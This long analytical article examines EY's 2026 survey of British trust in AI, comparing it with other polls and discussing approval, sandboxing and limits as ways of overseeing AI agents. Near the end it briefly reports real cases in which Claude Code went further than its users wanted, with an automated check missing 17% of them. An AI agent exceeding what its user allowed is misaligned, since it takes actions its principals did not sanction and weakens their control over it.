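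A chart in EY's global report gives a much higher average for companies, 57%, probably by mistake. EY wrote in the same report that less than half of people trust companies or governments to protect such data, and the figures for the 23 markets average 47%.

### Do the answers reflect AI or the institutions?

People who think companies are careless with data will say so whether or not the question mentions AI. In spring 2025, hackers stole customer data from Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. EY's British respondents may have remembered those thefts when they answered several months later, although the stolen data had no particular connection to AI.

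The international results suggest that people's views of institutions strongly affect their trust in AI. In Mexico, trust in companies was 15 points higher than trust in the government, while in Singapore trust in the government was 16 points higher. The wording about AI was the same for both, so the difference must come from how people see the two institutions. EY similarly wrote that AI trust is "filtered through" local views of government and organisations.

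Enthusiasm for AI doesn't guarantee trust either. South Koreans and Japanese feel more positive about AI than Britons, but fewer of them trust companies with their data. Across all 23 markets, trust in companies has a correlation of about 0.78 with the sentiment score and about 0.88 with trust in governments, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both correlations are strong, so views of AI probably play a part in trust in companies too. Some of the correlation may also arise because people in some countries agree more readily with survey statements in general.

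Britain's general trust in government was low before EY did its fieldwork. In the OECD's *Survey on Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* (2024), with interviews from 2023, 27% of people in the UK reported high or moderately high trust in the national government, compared with 39% across the OECD countries surveyed. The government that took office in 2024 was unpopular by September 2025, when 11% of 1,744 adults polled in Great Britain approved of its record and 72% disapproved.

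The 41% agreement in EY's survey isn't low for a British government institution, and there is little sign that adding AI to the question damaged trust in government. Fewer Britons would probably have agreed if they had been judging ministers. Many may have thought instead of the NHS or the tax office, which hold most of the data. Nearly half of the OECD's British respondents trusted the civil service, which is closer to EY's result, though the comparison is rough because the surveys used different scales.

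Other British evidence suggests that people worry about AI in particular. In June 2026, 77% of people told the ONS that the use of personal data without consent was a negative impact of AI. Someone could think this and still trust their own bank or doctor, because AI companies also collect text and pictures from the web, including those of people who have never used their products.

EY could separate attitudes to AI from attitudes to the organisations using it by giving half its respondents the same statements without the words "used by their AI systems". If 43% of that half also trusted companies to protect their data, mentioning AI would have made no difference to the answer.

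### What other British surveys measured

In the UK, 42% of people were willing to trust AI, according to KPMG (2025). This is the most direct British figure on trust in AI itself, and it comes from a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, one of EY's main competitors. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reported the full survey, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It defined trust as a willingness to rely on AI systems and share information with them, which is close to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition.

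That is almost the same as EY's 43%, but the match is largely a coincidence. A person can rely on a chatbot's recipes without trusting its maker to protect their messages, or trust their bank to protect their data but ignore its chatbot's advice. Of the same British respondents, 72% were unsure whether they could trust online content. This worry is about material that other people may have made with AI, and it affects even people who never use AI themselves.

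YouGov has asked about AI companies and about financial firms that use AI. The table sets its results beside the others.

| Survey | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EY, Dec 2025 to Jan 2026; 1,013 UK adults | Companies protecting data that their AI uses | 43% trusted them |
| EY, same survey | Governments protecting data that their AI uses | 41% trusted them |
| Gillespie and colleagues, Nov 2024 to Jan 2025; UK results | AI in general | 42% were willing to trust it |
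| YouGov, Jan 2025; 5,697 adults in Great Britain | Technology companies that create AI models | 18% favourable, 40% unfavourable |
| YouGov, published by Oct 2026; Britons | AI companies | About three in five unfavourable |
| YouGov, Britons | AI services from financial providers acting in customers' best interests | 15% agreed, 49% disagreed |

*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported YouGov's October finding that about three in five Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies. In YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025), 40% were unfavourable to AI model makers, though some of the difference may be due to the wording. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular than AI companies.

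Favourability is a weak guide to trust. People may dislike AI companies because of job losses, the use of artists' work or the behaviour of the companies' bosses, none of which has much to do with data security. EY's "companies" also include every shop, insurer and employer that uses AI, and many people who dislike OpenAI have no complaint about their insurer. So three in five Britons could dislike AI firms while 43% trust companies to protect their data.

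Financial firms are a better comparison for EY's survey, because they use AI on data that customers have already given them. The FCA's Consumer Duty, a rule introduced in 2023, requires these firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. In November 2026, YouGov's *Consumer Duty Index* examined whether customers trust financial firms to use AI in their interests. That question is mostly about benevolence, while EY's is mostly about ability and integrity.

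The distinction may help explain why YouGov's earlier result was so much lower than EY's. Only 15% of Britons agreed that AI services from financial providers act in customers' best interests, and 31% strongly disagreed. A bank and its customers both lose if hackers steal the customers' data, so people have some reason to expect the bank to protect it. But a bank can profit from recommending an expensive loan that a customer would be better off without. The surveys had different respondents, and EY asked about companies of every kind, so the distinction can't explain the whole 28-point gap.

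Growing hostility to banks is unlikely to have caused the low figure. According to YouGov, the share of Britons who thought that banks protect customers rose by 11 points between 2023 and 2025, as did the share who thought that banks communicate clearly. Britons can think better of their bank than before and still suspect that it will use AI mainly for its own benefit.

One in five people who already use AI for their finances told the FCA that they had uploaded personal financial documents. They may have trusted the AI company to keep the documents safe, or they may have decided that a quick explanation of a pension statement was worth the risk. Only the first reason would count as trust in EY's question.

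## Whether use has outrun trust

EY's UK release describes a "growing confidence gap" between what AI can do and how far people trust it. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Britons use AI a lot, and more than they used to.
2. They have little trust in the organisations behind it.
3. Their trust isn't keeping pace.
4. The use and the trust concern the same thing, so it makes sense to compare them.
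5. Low trust will hold back adoption unless organisations govern AI better.

EY never states that use and trust concern the same thing, but without that assumption there is no gap to close.

### Rising use and low trust

The evidence supports the claim about use. EY's figure rose from 70% to 74%, barely more than sampling error, but other surveys found much faster growth. Across the countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed, the share of people who had ever used an AI system rose from 40% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and weekly use nearly doubled, from 18% to 34%.

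Trust is also low, in that fewer than half of Britons express it. EY's figure of 43% for trust in companies may be a little high. In the 32-country survey behind Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 37% of Britons trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The average across the 32 countries was 47%, the same as EY's average for its 23 markets.

Ipsos also asked about use and trust in a single question, which bears more directly on EY's point. Half of Britons admitted to using AI tools that they don't fully trust, compared with 63% of people in the average country. And 74% of Britons did not trust AI's output enough to use it without checking. But "fully" is a high standard. Many people read the weather forecast and still take an umbrella in case it's wrong, much as someone might check a chatbot's answer before acting on it.

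### How the sentiment score works

EY would have to measure trust at least twice to show that it is falling behind use, and it has published no earlier British figures for its two statements about data. In EY's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents across 15 countries trusted governments to manage AI in line with their best interests. In 2026, 48% across 23 markets trusted governments to protect their data. These figures don't show that trust rose, because both the question and the countries changed.

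Two other British measures, the sentiment score and worry about security breaches, do allow a comparison. EY calculates the sentiment score by giving four answers equal weight and rescaling the total to run from 0 to 100.

Take an invented respondent, Helen, who is a bookkeeper in Hull, and suppose that each question has five possible answers, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Helen is fairly comfortable with AI (75) and finds it useful for her spreadsheets (75). She thinks it is costing the country jobs (25), and she has no strong feelings about its future (50). Her score is

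(75 + 75 + 25 + 50) ÷ 4 = 56.25,

which is close to the British average of 57. EY treats a score of around 50 as neutral and advises reading the score "directionally", as a guide to the general mood. Helen therefore counts as slightly positive, even though she thinks AI is bad for Britain.

Suppose her firm buys better software, and a year later she rates AI's effect on her own life at 100, which raises her score to 62.5. In the same year she reads about a data leak at an AI company and stops trusting such companies with her clients' records. The leak doesn't change her score unless it also changes how comfortable or excited she feels, because none of the four questions is about trust.

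### Britain's score went up

Britain's score rose from 54 in the 2025 wave to 57 in 2026, according to a chart in EY's Australia and New Zealand report. But the text on the same page lists the UK and France among the markets where sentiment declined.

The chart is more likely to be right. Its 2025 figure for Britain matches EY's global report from that year and EY's British press release. Its 2026 figure fits Britain's position in a list that EY sorted by score. France also gained three points, from 51 to 54, and no other country in both waves gained as much. Germany rose by two points, New Zealand stayed level and the other 11 countries fell.

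The chart's 2025 score for South Korea looks wrong. It is 79, but EY's 2025 report gave 86. The Australia and New Zealand report also gives two different 2025 averages for all other markets, 70 on one page and 71 on another. Using one Korean score instead of the other would change the average by about that much, but neither discrepancy affects Britain's rise.

Three points is a small change, though probably more than chance. EY hasn't published how widely individual scores vary. If their standard deviation is 25, the margin of error for the difference between two samples of about 1,000 people is

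1.96 × √(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,013) ≈ 2.2 points.

A change in the age mix does not explain the rise either. EY's 2025 scores for Britain were 71 for Gen Z, 67 for millennials, 42 for Gen X, 46 for baby boomers and 42 for the Silent Generation. Weighting those scores by the number of people from each generation in the 2026 sample gives an average of 54, the same as the 2025 result.

EY's argument fits the 15 original countries as a group better than it fits Britain. Across those countries, average use rose slightly between the waves while average sentiment fell, whereas in Britain both rose.

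| | AI use, 2025 | AI use, 2026 | Sentiment, 2025 | Sentiment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 original countries | 82% | 84% | 68 | 66 |
| UK | 70% | 74% | 54 | 57 |

### Worry over time

In EY's survey, 71% of Britons were worried about AI systems suffering security breaches in 2025, and 73% were in 2026. The margin of error for that change is about four points, so worry was high in both years but showed no clear increase, even though the data thefts from Marks & Spencer and the Co-op happened between the two waves.

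Other organisations have found British opinion of AI getting worse. The ONS found that the share of people who disagree that AI will benefit them has almost doubled since November 2023. Ipsos found that excitement about products and services that use AI fell by eight points in one year. King's College London found a smaller shift over nearly three years.

| Survey and answer | Earlier results | Latest result |
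|---|---|---|
| EY: worried about security breaches | 71% (Dec 2024 to Jan 2025) | 73% (Dec 2025 to Jan 2026) |
| ONS: disagree that AI will benefit them | 14% (Nov 2023), 20% (Aug 2025) | 27% (June 2026) |
| ONS: agree that AI will benefit them | 38% (Nov 2023) | 36% (June 2026) |
| Ipsos: excited by products and services using AI | 37% (2025) | 29% (2026) |
| Ipsos: such products have more benefits than drawbacks | 46% (2023) | 38% (2026) |
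| King's College London: AI has more risks than benefits | 48% (Oct 2023) | 52% (June 2026) |

Few enthusiasts seem to have changed their minds, and most of the new sceptics probably had no firm view before. In the ONS figures, agreement fell by only two points, while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%.

Public unease seems to have grown further in the autumn. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry was growing in September 2026, after a week of prominent warnings. In the same month, Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety about technology in Britain.

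These results are hard to reconcile with a rising sentiment score, particularly since excitement is one of its four components. Timing may explain some of the difference, since EY finished interviewing in January 2026 and the ONS and King's College London polls took place in June. The questions also differ. Half of EY's score concerns a person's own comfort and experience, which can improve as their view of AI's wider effects gets worse. EY could show whether that happened by publishing the British average for each component.

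EY's own data gave little support for its claim in May that British trust was falling behind. Independent polls do show that attitudes to AI have worsened as more people use it. But EY's 43% and 41% figures concern trust in the organisations that hold people's data, and the polls don't show a fall in that.

Ringelheim said that trust is not keeping pace "with technological capability". AI's capability certainly grew during 2025, but it can't be measured in the same units as a survey percentage, so no result could show the two keeping pace. Trust also shouldn't rise automatically with capability. People have good reason to be warier of an agent that can empty their bank account than of a less capable one that can only read the balance.

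### A route planner and an unsupervised agent

A person can sensibly use AI without being comfortable with its full autonomy. Suppose a driver uses a map app every morning. The app sometimes recommends a slow road, which adds ten minutes, but the driver can ignore it. The same driver wouldn't let an agent choose and buy their car insurance unsupervised, because a mistake might leave them uninsured without their knowing. If they think of the app as AI, they belong to the 74% in EY's survey who use AI, but not to the 14% who are comfortable with full autonomy.

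If all Britons thought like this driver, EY would find 100% using AI and nobody comfortable with full autonomy. The gap would be as wide as possible, yet everyone might trust the technology as much as they should. The gap can also grow without any change in trust. If phone makers labelled more of their existing features as AI, reported use might rise from 74% to 90%, which would widen the gap from 60 points to 76.

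Use is also hard to compare with trust in companies, because a customer who gives a shop's chatbot nothing more private than an order number needs little trust in how the shop handles data. People can worry about one aspect of AI while relying on another. DSIT found that 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, but accuracy matters little to someone who wants ideas for a birthday message.

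Still, since 74% of EY's respondents had used AI and only 43% trusted companies with their data, at least 31%, or about two in five users, must have used AI without saying they had that trust. Some of them had no view on companies and data, and others had used AI only to look up a route. But anyone in this group who told a chatbot about their health or debts did use AI ahead of trust in EY's sense.

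### Does low trust hold back adoption?

EY has given three different accounts of how trust affects use in little more than a year. In 2025, EY wrote that people were more open to AI than their behaviour suggested. It attributed this "adoption gap" to concerns about trust, privacy and control, as well as a shortage of suitable products. In its global report of March 2026, EY wrote that concerns were "not slowing adoption" and that people weren't waiting for perfect trust. By May, EY was presenting low trust in Britain as a reason for stronger governance, and greater confidence as a way to increase adoption.

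The method behind the 2025 account made the gap look bigger than it was. EY's chart covered nine areas of life and work, in which between 37% and 67% of people had used AI. It set those percentages beside sentiment scores of 77 to 84, which it labelled "openness". A score of 84 does not mean that 84% of people are willing to use AI. The scores also came only from people who had already used AI in the area concerned. Suppose that 40% of people had used AI for their finances, with an average score of 84. To produce the overall average of 68 that EY reported, everyone else must have scored about 57:

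0.40 × 84 + 0.60 × 57 ≈ 68.

The people who had yet to use AI for their finances would then have been far less open than the chart implied.

The claim that concerns are not slowing adoption is also hard to establish, because use can rise and still be lower than it would have been without them. In the King's College London poll, the most common reasons for limiting AI use were concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%) and a preference for working in the usual way (22%). LBC reported in September 2026 that around a third of people aged 18 to 34 had stopped using AI or cut down because of recent warnings about its dangers. Milmo (2025), in *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank*, reported that lack of trust was the biggest barrier to adoption in a poll of more than 3,700 adults commissioned by the Tony Blair Institute, which wants faster adoption.

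These polls rely on the reasons people give, and it is easier to say "I don't trust it" than "I never got round to it". But according to Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* (2026), 68% of those who were very concerned about dependency on AI used AI tools, compared with 69% of all adults. Some may have become concerned because they noticed how much they relied on it. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that 48% would rather avoid AI, yet 43% expected to use it in future and only 26% did not. In October 2026, YouGov concluded that concerns about privacy and trust did not appear to be stopping regular use.

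The British evidence suggests that worry makes some people use AI less but rarely makes them give it up, so there is some truth in each of EY's three accounts. All three ended with the same advice, that organisations should build trust. EY gives this advice whether it says people use AI less than they would like or more than they trust it, so the advice doesn't depend much on the survey. EY also has a commercial interest in giving it.

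Better governance may also do little to reassure people who worry about their jobs, because a company can protect its customers' data perfectly and still automate their work. About one in three UK adults, and nearly half of those under 50, think AI could put their job at risk, according to the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*. Seven in ten of the public told King's College London that they were worried about AI's economic impact.

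### The case for EY's reading

EY is more persuasive about future AI use than about current use. People can use tools they don't fully trust as long as they can check the results, and most Britons say they do check them. Checking offers much less protection when an agent acts by itself. Someone who trusts a chatbot enough to ask it about mortgages may not trust it enough to let it switch their lender.

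AI use has also spread to more serious matters. EY found that between its two survey waves, the share of people worldwide who described symptoms to AI and asked what was wrong rose from 19% to 26%. The share who discussed their feelings or mental health with it rose from 15% to 17%. EY also reports that use of self-driving vehicles rose from 5% to 9%, though most of those respondents had probably used driver assistance instead. As people tell AI more about their health, a leak would do more harm, and their trust in the companies that hold the data matters more.

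The examples come from a chart of the largest increases, so they leave out uses that became less common. EY reported that the share of respondents worldwide who had used AI to apply for government services or benefits fell from 20% to 13%. The eight markets EY added in 2026 could also account for part of any change.

Across the 23 markets, people tend to use AI more where they feel better about it, with a correlation of about 0.83 between use and the sentiment score. But EY argues that using AI builds confidence, so high use may be partly the cause of good feeling. Japan is an exception to the pattern, with the lowest use, 69%, despite a score of 66. Finland is another. It has the joint-lowest score, 52, yet 85% of Finns had used AI, so low enthusiasm doesn't prevent widespread use, at least of AI in EY's broad sense.

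EY's forecast therefore makes most sense for agents that spend money or handle private records. EY could use its existing survey answers to test the forecast, by checking whether British users who distrust companies with their data are less likely to want autonomous AI than those who trust them. If there is no difference, better data protection is unlikely to make people delegate more to AI.

### Are the heaviest users the most sceptical?

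In its May 2026 release, EY also claimed that scepticism is "often highest" among those who use AI most, particularly educated, white-collar workers. EY interpreted this to mean that familiarity raises people's expectations without reassuring them. It gave no figures and did not say what these users were sceptical about.

EY's published scores mostly show the opposite. In its 2026 survey, graduates in markets outside Australia and New Zealand had an average sentiment score of 71, compared with 60 for people who had only finished high school and 52 for those who had not finished it. The Australian figures were 55, 47 and 40. In 2025, people in professional roles outside Australia and New Zealand scored 75, and those in service roles scored 66.

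Frequent users were also more positive. In 2025, EY grouped respondents by score and counted how many kinds of AI application each group had used in the past six months. Comfortable people, with scores of 75 or more, had used 15 on average. The neutral group had used six, and uncomfortable people, with scores of 25 or less, three.

Both results could still be true, because liking AI is different from trusting institutions. A software engineer may love working with AI but, knowing how companies store the conversations, trust those companies less than a neighbour who has never thought about it does. The invented figures below show how this could work in Britain. They use the actual share of graduates in EY's sample and reproduce the British sentiment score and figure for trust in companies.

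| Invented example | Share of sample | Sentiment score | Trust companies with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 59% | 62 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 41% | 50 | 47% |
| All respondents | 100% | 57 | 43% |

In this example, graduates are keener on AI and more sceptical of companies. In 2025, EY grouped respondents into types, including a similar group called "tech champions", who used AI often and saw long-term benefits but still wanted regulation. They made up 15% of the British sample. Another 36% were "AI rejectors", whom EY described as resisting AI altogether. But 70% of Britons had used AI, so at least 6% of the sample must have been rejectors who had used it.

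Other British research supports a milder version of EY's claim. Jack Stilgoe, one of the researchers behind the King's College London poll, said that even the people who use AI most are ambivalent about it. Gen Z were more likely than millennials and baby boomers to use AI regularly, but they were also more likely to limit their use, and they thought AI had more risks than benefits. Gen Z also had the highest British sentiment score in EY's 2025 survey. That score includes no question about risk, so a 22-year-old who finds AI exciting and helpful could score well with EY and still tell King's College London that its risks outweigh its benefits.

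The Tony Blair Institute similarly reported that people with good personal experiences of AI remained concerned about its effects on society. But it found more confidence among workers in technology and professional services than among those in health care and education, which doesn't fit EY's description of sceptical white-collar workers. YouGov's October 2026 polling is a bigger problem for EY because it covers institutions as well as the technology. Hale reported that the more often Britons used AI, the better they thought of AI companies.

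Heavy users may well have more specific complaints about AI than other people, since they see more of its mistakes, but nothing published shows that they are the most sceptical group. EY could settle this by publishing a table of Britons' trust in companies and governments by education and frequency of use.

### Comparing scores between countries

Britain is tied with Sweden and the United States for 15th place among 23 countries on the 2026 sentiment score. In 2025, it was joint 12th of 15. Among those same 15 countries, it is now joint ninth, because its score rose while most others fell.

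The make-up of the samples limits how much these rankings can show. EY's British sample has too many graduates, who tend to have higher scores. If they score 10 points more than everyone else, correcting their share from 59% to about 35% would lower the British score by

(0.59 − 0.35) × 10 = 2.4 points,

to about 55. In India, where nine in ten respondents had a degree, the correction would be larger. The panels matter as well. Verian's *Artificial intelligence January 2026* (2026) explains that its panel admits only people at a controlled sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's database. That costs more than letting any adult join, but usually produces a better sample. EY doesn't describe how it found its respondents in each country, so the quality could vary from one to another.

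People in different countries also use survey scales differently. In some, those who like something tend to choose "strongly agree", while in others they prefer "agree" and avoid the ends of the scale. Two countries could therefore hold the same opinions of AI, with nine in ten people liking it and the tenth disliking it, and still get different average scores. If everyone in one country picked an extreme answer, worth 100 or 0, the average would be 90. If everyone in the other picked a moderate answer, worth 75 or 25, it would be 70. That 20-point difference is as large as the one between India and Japan in EY's 2026 results.

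A general habit of agreeing could have a similar effect. India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and China are near the top of most of EY's lists of agreement with positive statements about AI, and also of agreement that accurate AI needs no human oversight. But the habit can't explain everything, because it would also raise agreement with statements of worry. Respondents in the other markets were less likely than Australians to worry about losing skills to AI (70% against 81%) or about AI becoming uncontrollable (68% against 77%).

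Other surveys confirm the broad pattern. Ipsos puts Britain in an anxious group with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, and all six are among the nine lowest-scoring countries in EY's survey. People in these countries are more negative than western Europeans, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. EY's results agree for Germany, Italy and Denmark, which score 61 or 62, but France scores lower than Britain. A three-point difference between two countries with different languages is too small to mean much, but the gap between Britain and India or China is probably real, even if its exact size is unreliable. Comparing Britain's results with those from a year earlier avoids most of these problems, since the language and answering habits stay the same.

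## What human oversight people ask for and what it achieves

EY's remedy for low trust includes what Ringelheim called "visible human oversight", but its UK release doesn't explain what the human would do. Oversight can take several forms, which catch different mistakes. A person can approve an agent's action beforehand, watch the agent work, or reverse the result, and someone independent can inspect the whole system.

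Suppose Ruth asks an agent to buy black ink for her printer, which takes a 304 cartridge. The agent picks a 305, which looks almost the same, costs £22 and doesn't fit.

If Ruth has to approve the purchase, she sees the cartridge, the seller and the price before the agent pays. She would easily spot a price of £220, but she would notice that the 305 is the wrong cartridge only if she remembered what her printer takes or got up to look, which is the chore she wanted to avoid. The approval screen also can't show her cheaper sellers that the agent never checked.

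If she is watching when the agent types "305" into a search box, she can stop it before it spends anything. But the agent may finish in seconds, and watching a longer job from start to finish takes nearly as much time as doing it herself. If she reads the log later, she can find out how the mistake happened but can't prevent it.

Reversal works even if Ruth doesn't check the order until the parcel arrives. If the cartridge doesn't fit, she can send it back. She may have to pay the postage, and if she leaves the box in a drawer for two months, she will probably be too late. Some actions, such as sending a private message to the wrong person, can't be reversed.

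An outside inspector could give the agent a thousand shopping tasks and discover that it orders the wrong model in 4% of them, or that it favours sellers who pay its maker a commission. Ruth couldn't discover either from her own few orders. But the inspection won't stop her order, and an update to the agent can make the inspector's findings out of date.

Real products combine these arrangements. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, book travel and send emails, in Britain on 24 November 2026. It can't buy anything without the user's approval, and a separate "security agent" checks its actions against the user's permissions, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). The security agent is software, so no human does this second check. It could block a purchase Ruth hadn't permitted, but would probably let the 305 through because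 she had permitted the agent to buy ink.

### What people want from a shopping agent

EY asked respondents what they would need to feel comfortable letting an AI assistant act for them when shopping online. The table gives the average for the 21 markets other than Australia and New Zealand. These include Britain, but EY has not published the British figures separately.

| Condition | Chose it | Closest form of oversight |
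|---|---|---|
| A guarantee of no charge without notice | 41% | Warning or receipt |
| Easy ways to review, pause or turn off the assistant | 39% | Watching |
| Clear explanations of what it is doing | 36% | Watching |
| Clear accountability if it goes wrong | 35% | Someone to answer for mistakes |
| Transparent reasons for recommendations or prices | 33% | Watching |
| Privacy settings | 33% | Limits set beforehand |
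| Time to cancel or undo a purchase | 33% | Reversal |
| Spending and product limits | 31% | Limits set beforehand |
| Automatic handover for a big or sensitive purchase | 29% | Approval of some purchases |
| Independent checks that it is fair and unbiased | 28% | Outside inspection |
| Control over which brands or stores it uses | 26% | Limits set beforehand |
| None of these | 14% | |

No condition attracted a majority, but people could choose several. The shares for the 11 conditions add up to 364%, so the 86% who chose at least one picked about four on average. New Zealanders who chose any averaged between five and six. Most people seem to want a combination of safeguards, and the number of conditions they chose matters more than how the conditions ranked.

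EY left out the most obvious option, approving every purchase. The closest item covers only big or sensitive purchases. "Notice" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a warning before the payment or a receipt afterwards. So EY's results can't show how many people want to approve everything, although 72% of Britons told YouGov that they would never trust AI to act for them without their approval.

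EY treats "none of these" as a refusal to let an assistant shop at all. People who would let it shop without conditions would have to choose the same answer, though there are probably few of them. In Australia, 26% chose it, but 49% said in another question that they would not use AI to shop for household items. At least 23% of Australians therefore rejected AI shopping in one question and named conditions for it in the other. Their refusal may be less firm than it looked, or they may have ticked safeguards they thought sensible for other people.

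### Two opposite statements about oversight

EY's reports present public opinion on human oversight in opposite ways. In the Australia and New Zealand report, 26% of people in Australia, 22% in New Zealand and 31% in the other 21 markets agreed that human oversight "isn't needed" if AI makes decisions on its own and is accurate. In its global report, EY wrote that seven in ten agree that human oversight "remains essential".

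The two results may come from a single question. Averaged across all 23 markets, about 30% agreed that oversight isn't needed, and EY may have subtracted that figure from 100 and described the remaining 70% as supporters of oversight. EY's Irish article also suggests this, since it reports that 73% believe oversight is needed "even when AI is accurate", which is the reverse of the same statement.

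If EY calculated the 70% by subtraction, it includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed. More than a third of Britons had no clear view on whether foreign AI is as trustworthy as domestic AI. If a fifth of respondents were neutral about oversight, only half would have supported it.

Another possible source is EY's question about whether people worried about AI becoming uncontrollable without clear human oversight, for which the average across all 23 markets was 69%. But people can worry about uncontrollable AI without thinking that a person should check every accurate decision. EY could clear this up by publishing how many people disagreed with the original statement.

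The condition "and is accurate" also makes the answers harder to interpret, because people usually need some oversight to find out whether an AI is accurate. A respondent could agree that a perfectly accurate agent needs no supervision and still want to supervise every agent they have used.

### Who should answer for AI, and who should make the rules

EY's respondents divided almost evenly over whether regulators, builders or deployers should be accountable for AI's decisions, but the survey listed the makers of AI under two separate options. Outside Australia and New Zealand, 12% chose the people who trained or programmed the AI. Adding those who chose the organisation that built it brings the total to 35%, well above the 24% who chose regulators. Another 13% chose individual users, and 7% didn't know.

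The British result on regulation is clearer, with 81% agreeing that the country should have stronger rules for how organisations can use AI. The figure was the same in Australia and New Zealand, and higher only in India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. EY also found that 65% of Britons wanted governments to focus on overseeing AI rather than building it for their own services.

Support for rules doesn't indicate dislike of AI. Support was highest in India (87%), which also has the highest sentiment score, and lowest in Finland (58%), which shares the lowest. Across the 23 markets, the two measures have a correlation of only about 0.2. EY mentioned no costs and named no particular rule, so people may have had very different rules in mind. They answered before the main British changes of 2026, so the 81% doesn't measure support for them.

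Support for independent review depends heavily on how the question is asked. Worldwide, 67% agreed that they would trust AI more if an independent group reviewed it for safety and fairness, but only 28% picked independent checks from a list of conditions for shopping with AI. Agreeing that review would increase trust is easier than choosing it over other protections on the list, such as a refund or an off-switch.

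### Does a human check make delegation safe?

Much of the case for oversight depends on people noticing when a machine is wrong. Psychologists have found a tendency to accept a machine's errors, called *automation bias*, even among experts.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written medical cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. All the doctors had taken a course on AI and were free to ignore the advice.

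*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found a similar weakness with everyday agents. In the study, 248 people used an AI agent for tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, and could review its plan and actions. Their involvement helped in some conditions, but they often trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong, the same kind of mistake as the 305 cartridge.

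Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
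| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Human oversight is difficult partly because reliable machines are dull to watch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. People caught 82% of the missed faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but 33% when it stayed constant. Similarly, people may stop checking an AI agent's orders after it has bought the right thing 50 times.

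In EY's survey, 36% of respondents wanted explanations from a shopping agent, but explanations can make people less critical. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. For example, a message that the 305 is "a popular choice for home printers" might reassure Ruth when she ought to check.

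None of these experiments tested people buying goods for themselves. Ruth may catch more of the mistakes that show up on an approval screen, because she knows what she wants, whereas a radiologist has to interpret an unclear image. But Ruth has less reason to concentrate, with £22 at stake.

### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks about everything can also cause *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. That figure doesn't prove fatigue, because most of the requests were probably harmless, but someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to read the next one carefully.

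Medicine offers better evidence, because doctors receive computer alerts all day. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders for 112 primary care clinicians and found that each extra reminder per patient visit made them about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Some ignored reminders were doubtless irrelevant, but the steady decline suggests that the number of reminders also affects whether clinicians accept them.

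People don't automatically dismiss every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, which were often false alarms. In both browsers, users clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. The warnings differed in design as well as in how often they were justified, so the study can't isolate the effect of false alarms.

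### Limits, undo periods and selective approval

These findings support asking less often and relying more on limits and refunds. A simple calculation shows when that works. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a year for Ruth, 90 costing £15 and ten costing £200, and gets 2% of them wrong. The expected cost of its mistakes is

0.02 × (90 × £15 + 10 × £200) = £67.

If it asks her about all 100 purchases and fatigue from the requests means she catches only 20% of the mistakes, £54 of the loss remains. If it asks only about the ten expensive purchases and she catches 80% of those mistakes, £35 remains. If she can also recover 80% of the cost of any mistake, the loss falls to £11 with constant requests and £7 with selective ones. In this example, the right to a refund saves more than either kind of approval.

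The amounts are invented, and the result depends on how much her attention declines as she checks more purchases. If she could check all 100 as carefully as ten, approving everything would leave only £13 before refunds, and selective approval would be the worse choice. The evidence on reminders makes it unlikely that she could.

Some direct evidence supports limiting what an AI agent can access. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to certain files and websites cut its permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. The agent could work freely inside the boundary and had to ask only before crossing it. Anthropic later added an automated check that selects which actions to block. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, so users still need a way to undo the agent's actions when software replaces a tired human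 reviewer.

The first British purchase by an agent using cardless payment also relied on limits. The agent ordered nine mini pizzas from Papa John's in the FCA's sandbox, a supervised setting for trying new products with real customers. Lloyds Bank had agreed a maximum for each transaction and each month, and nobody gave the agent the account's security details, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026). Muse pays with the customer's bank card, which has no such built-in limit. Meta turned down the FCA's suggestion to test Muse in the sandbox before launch.

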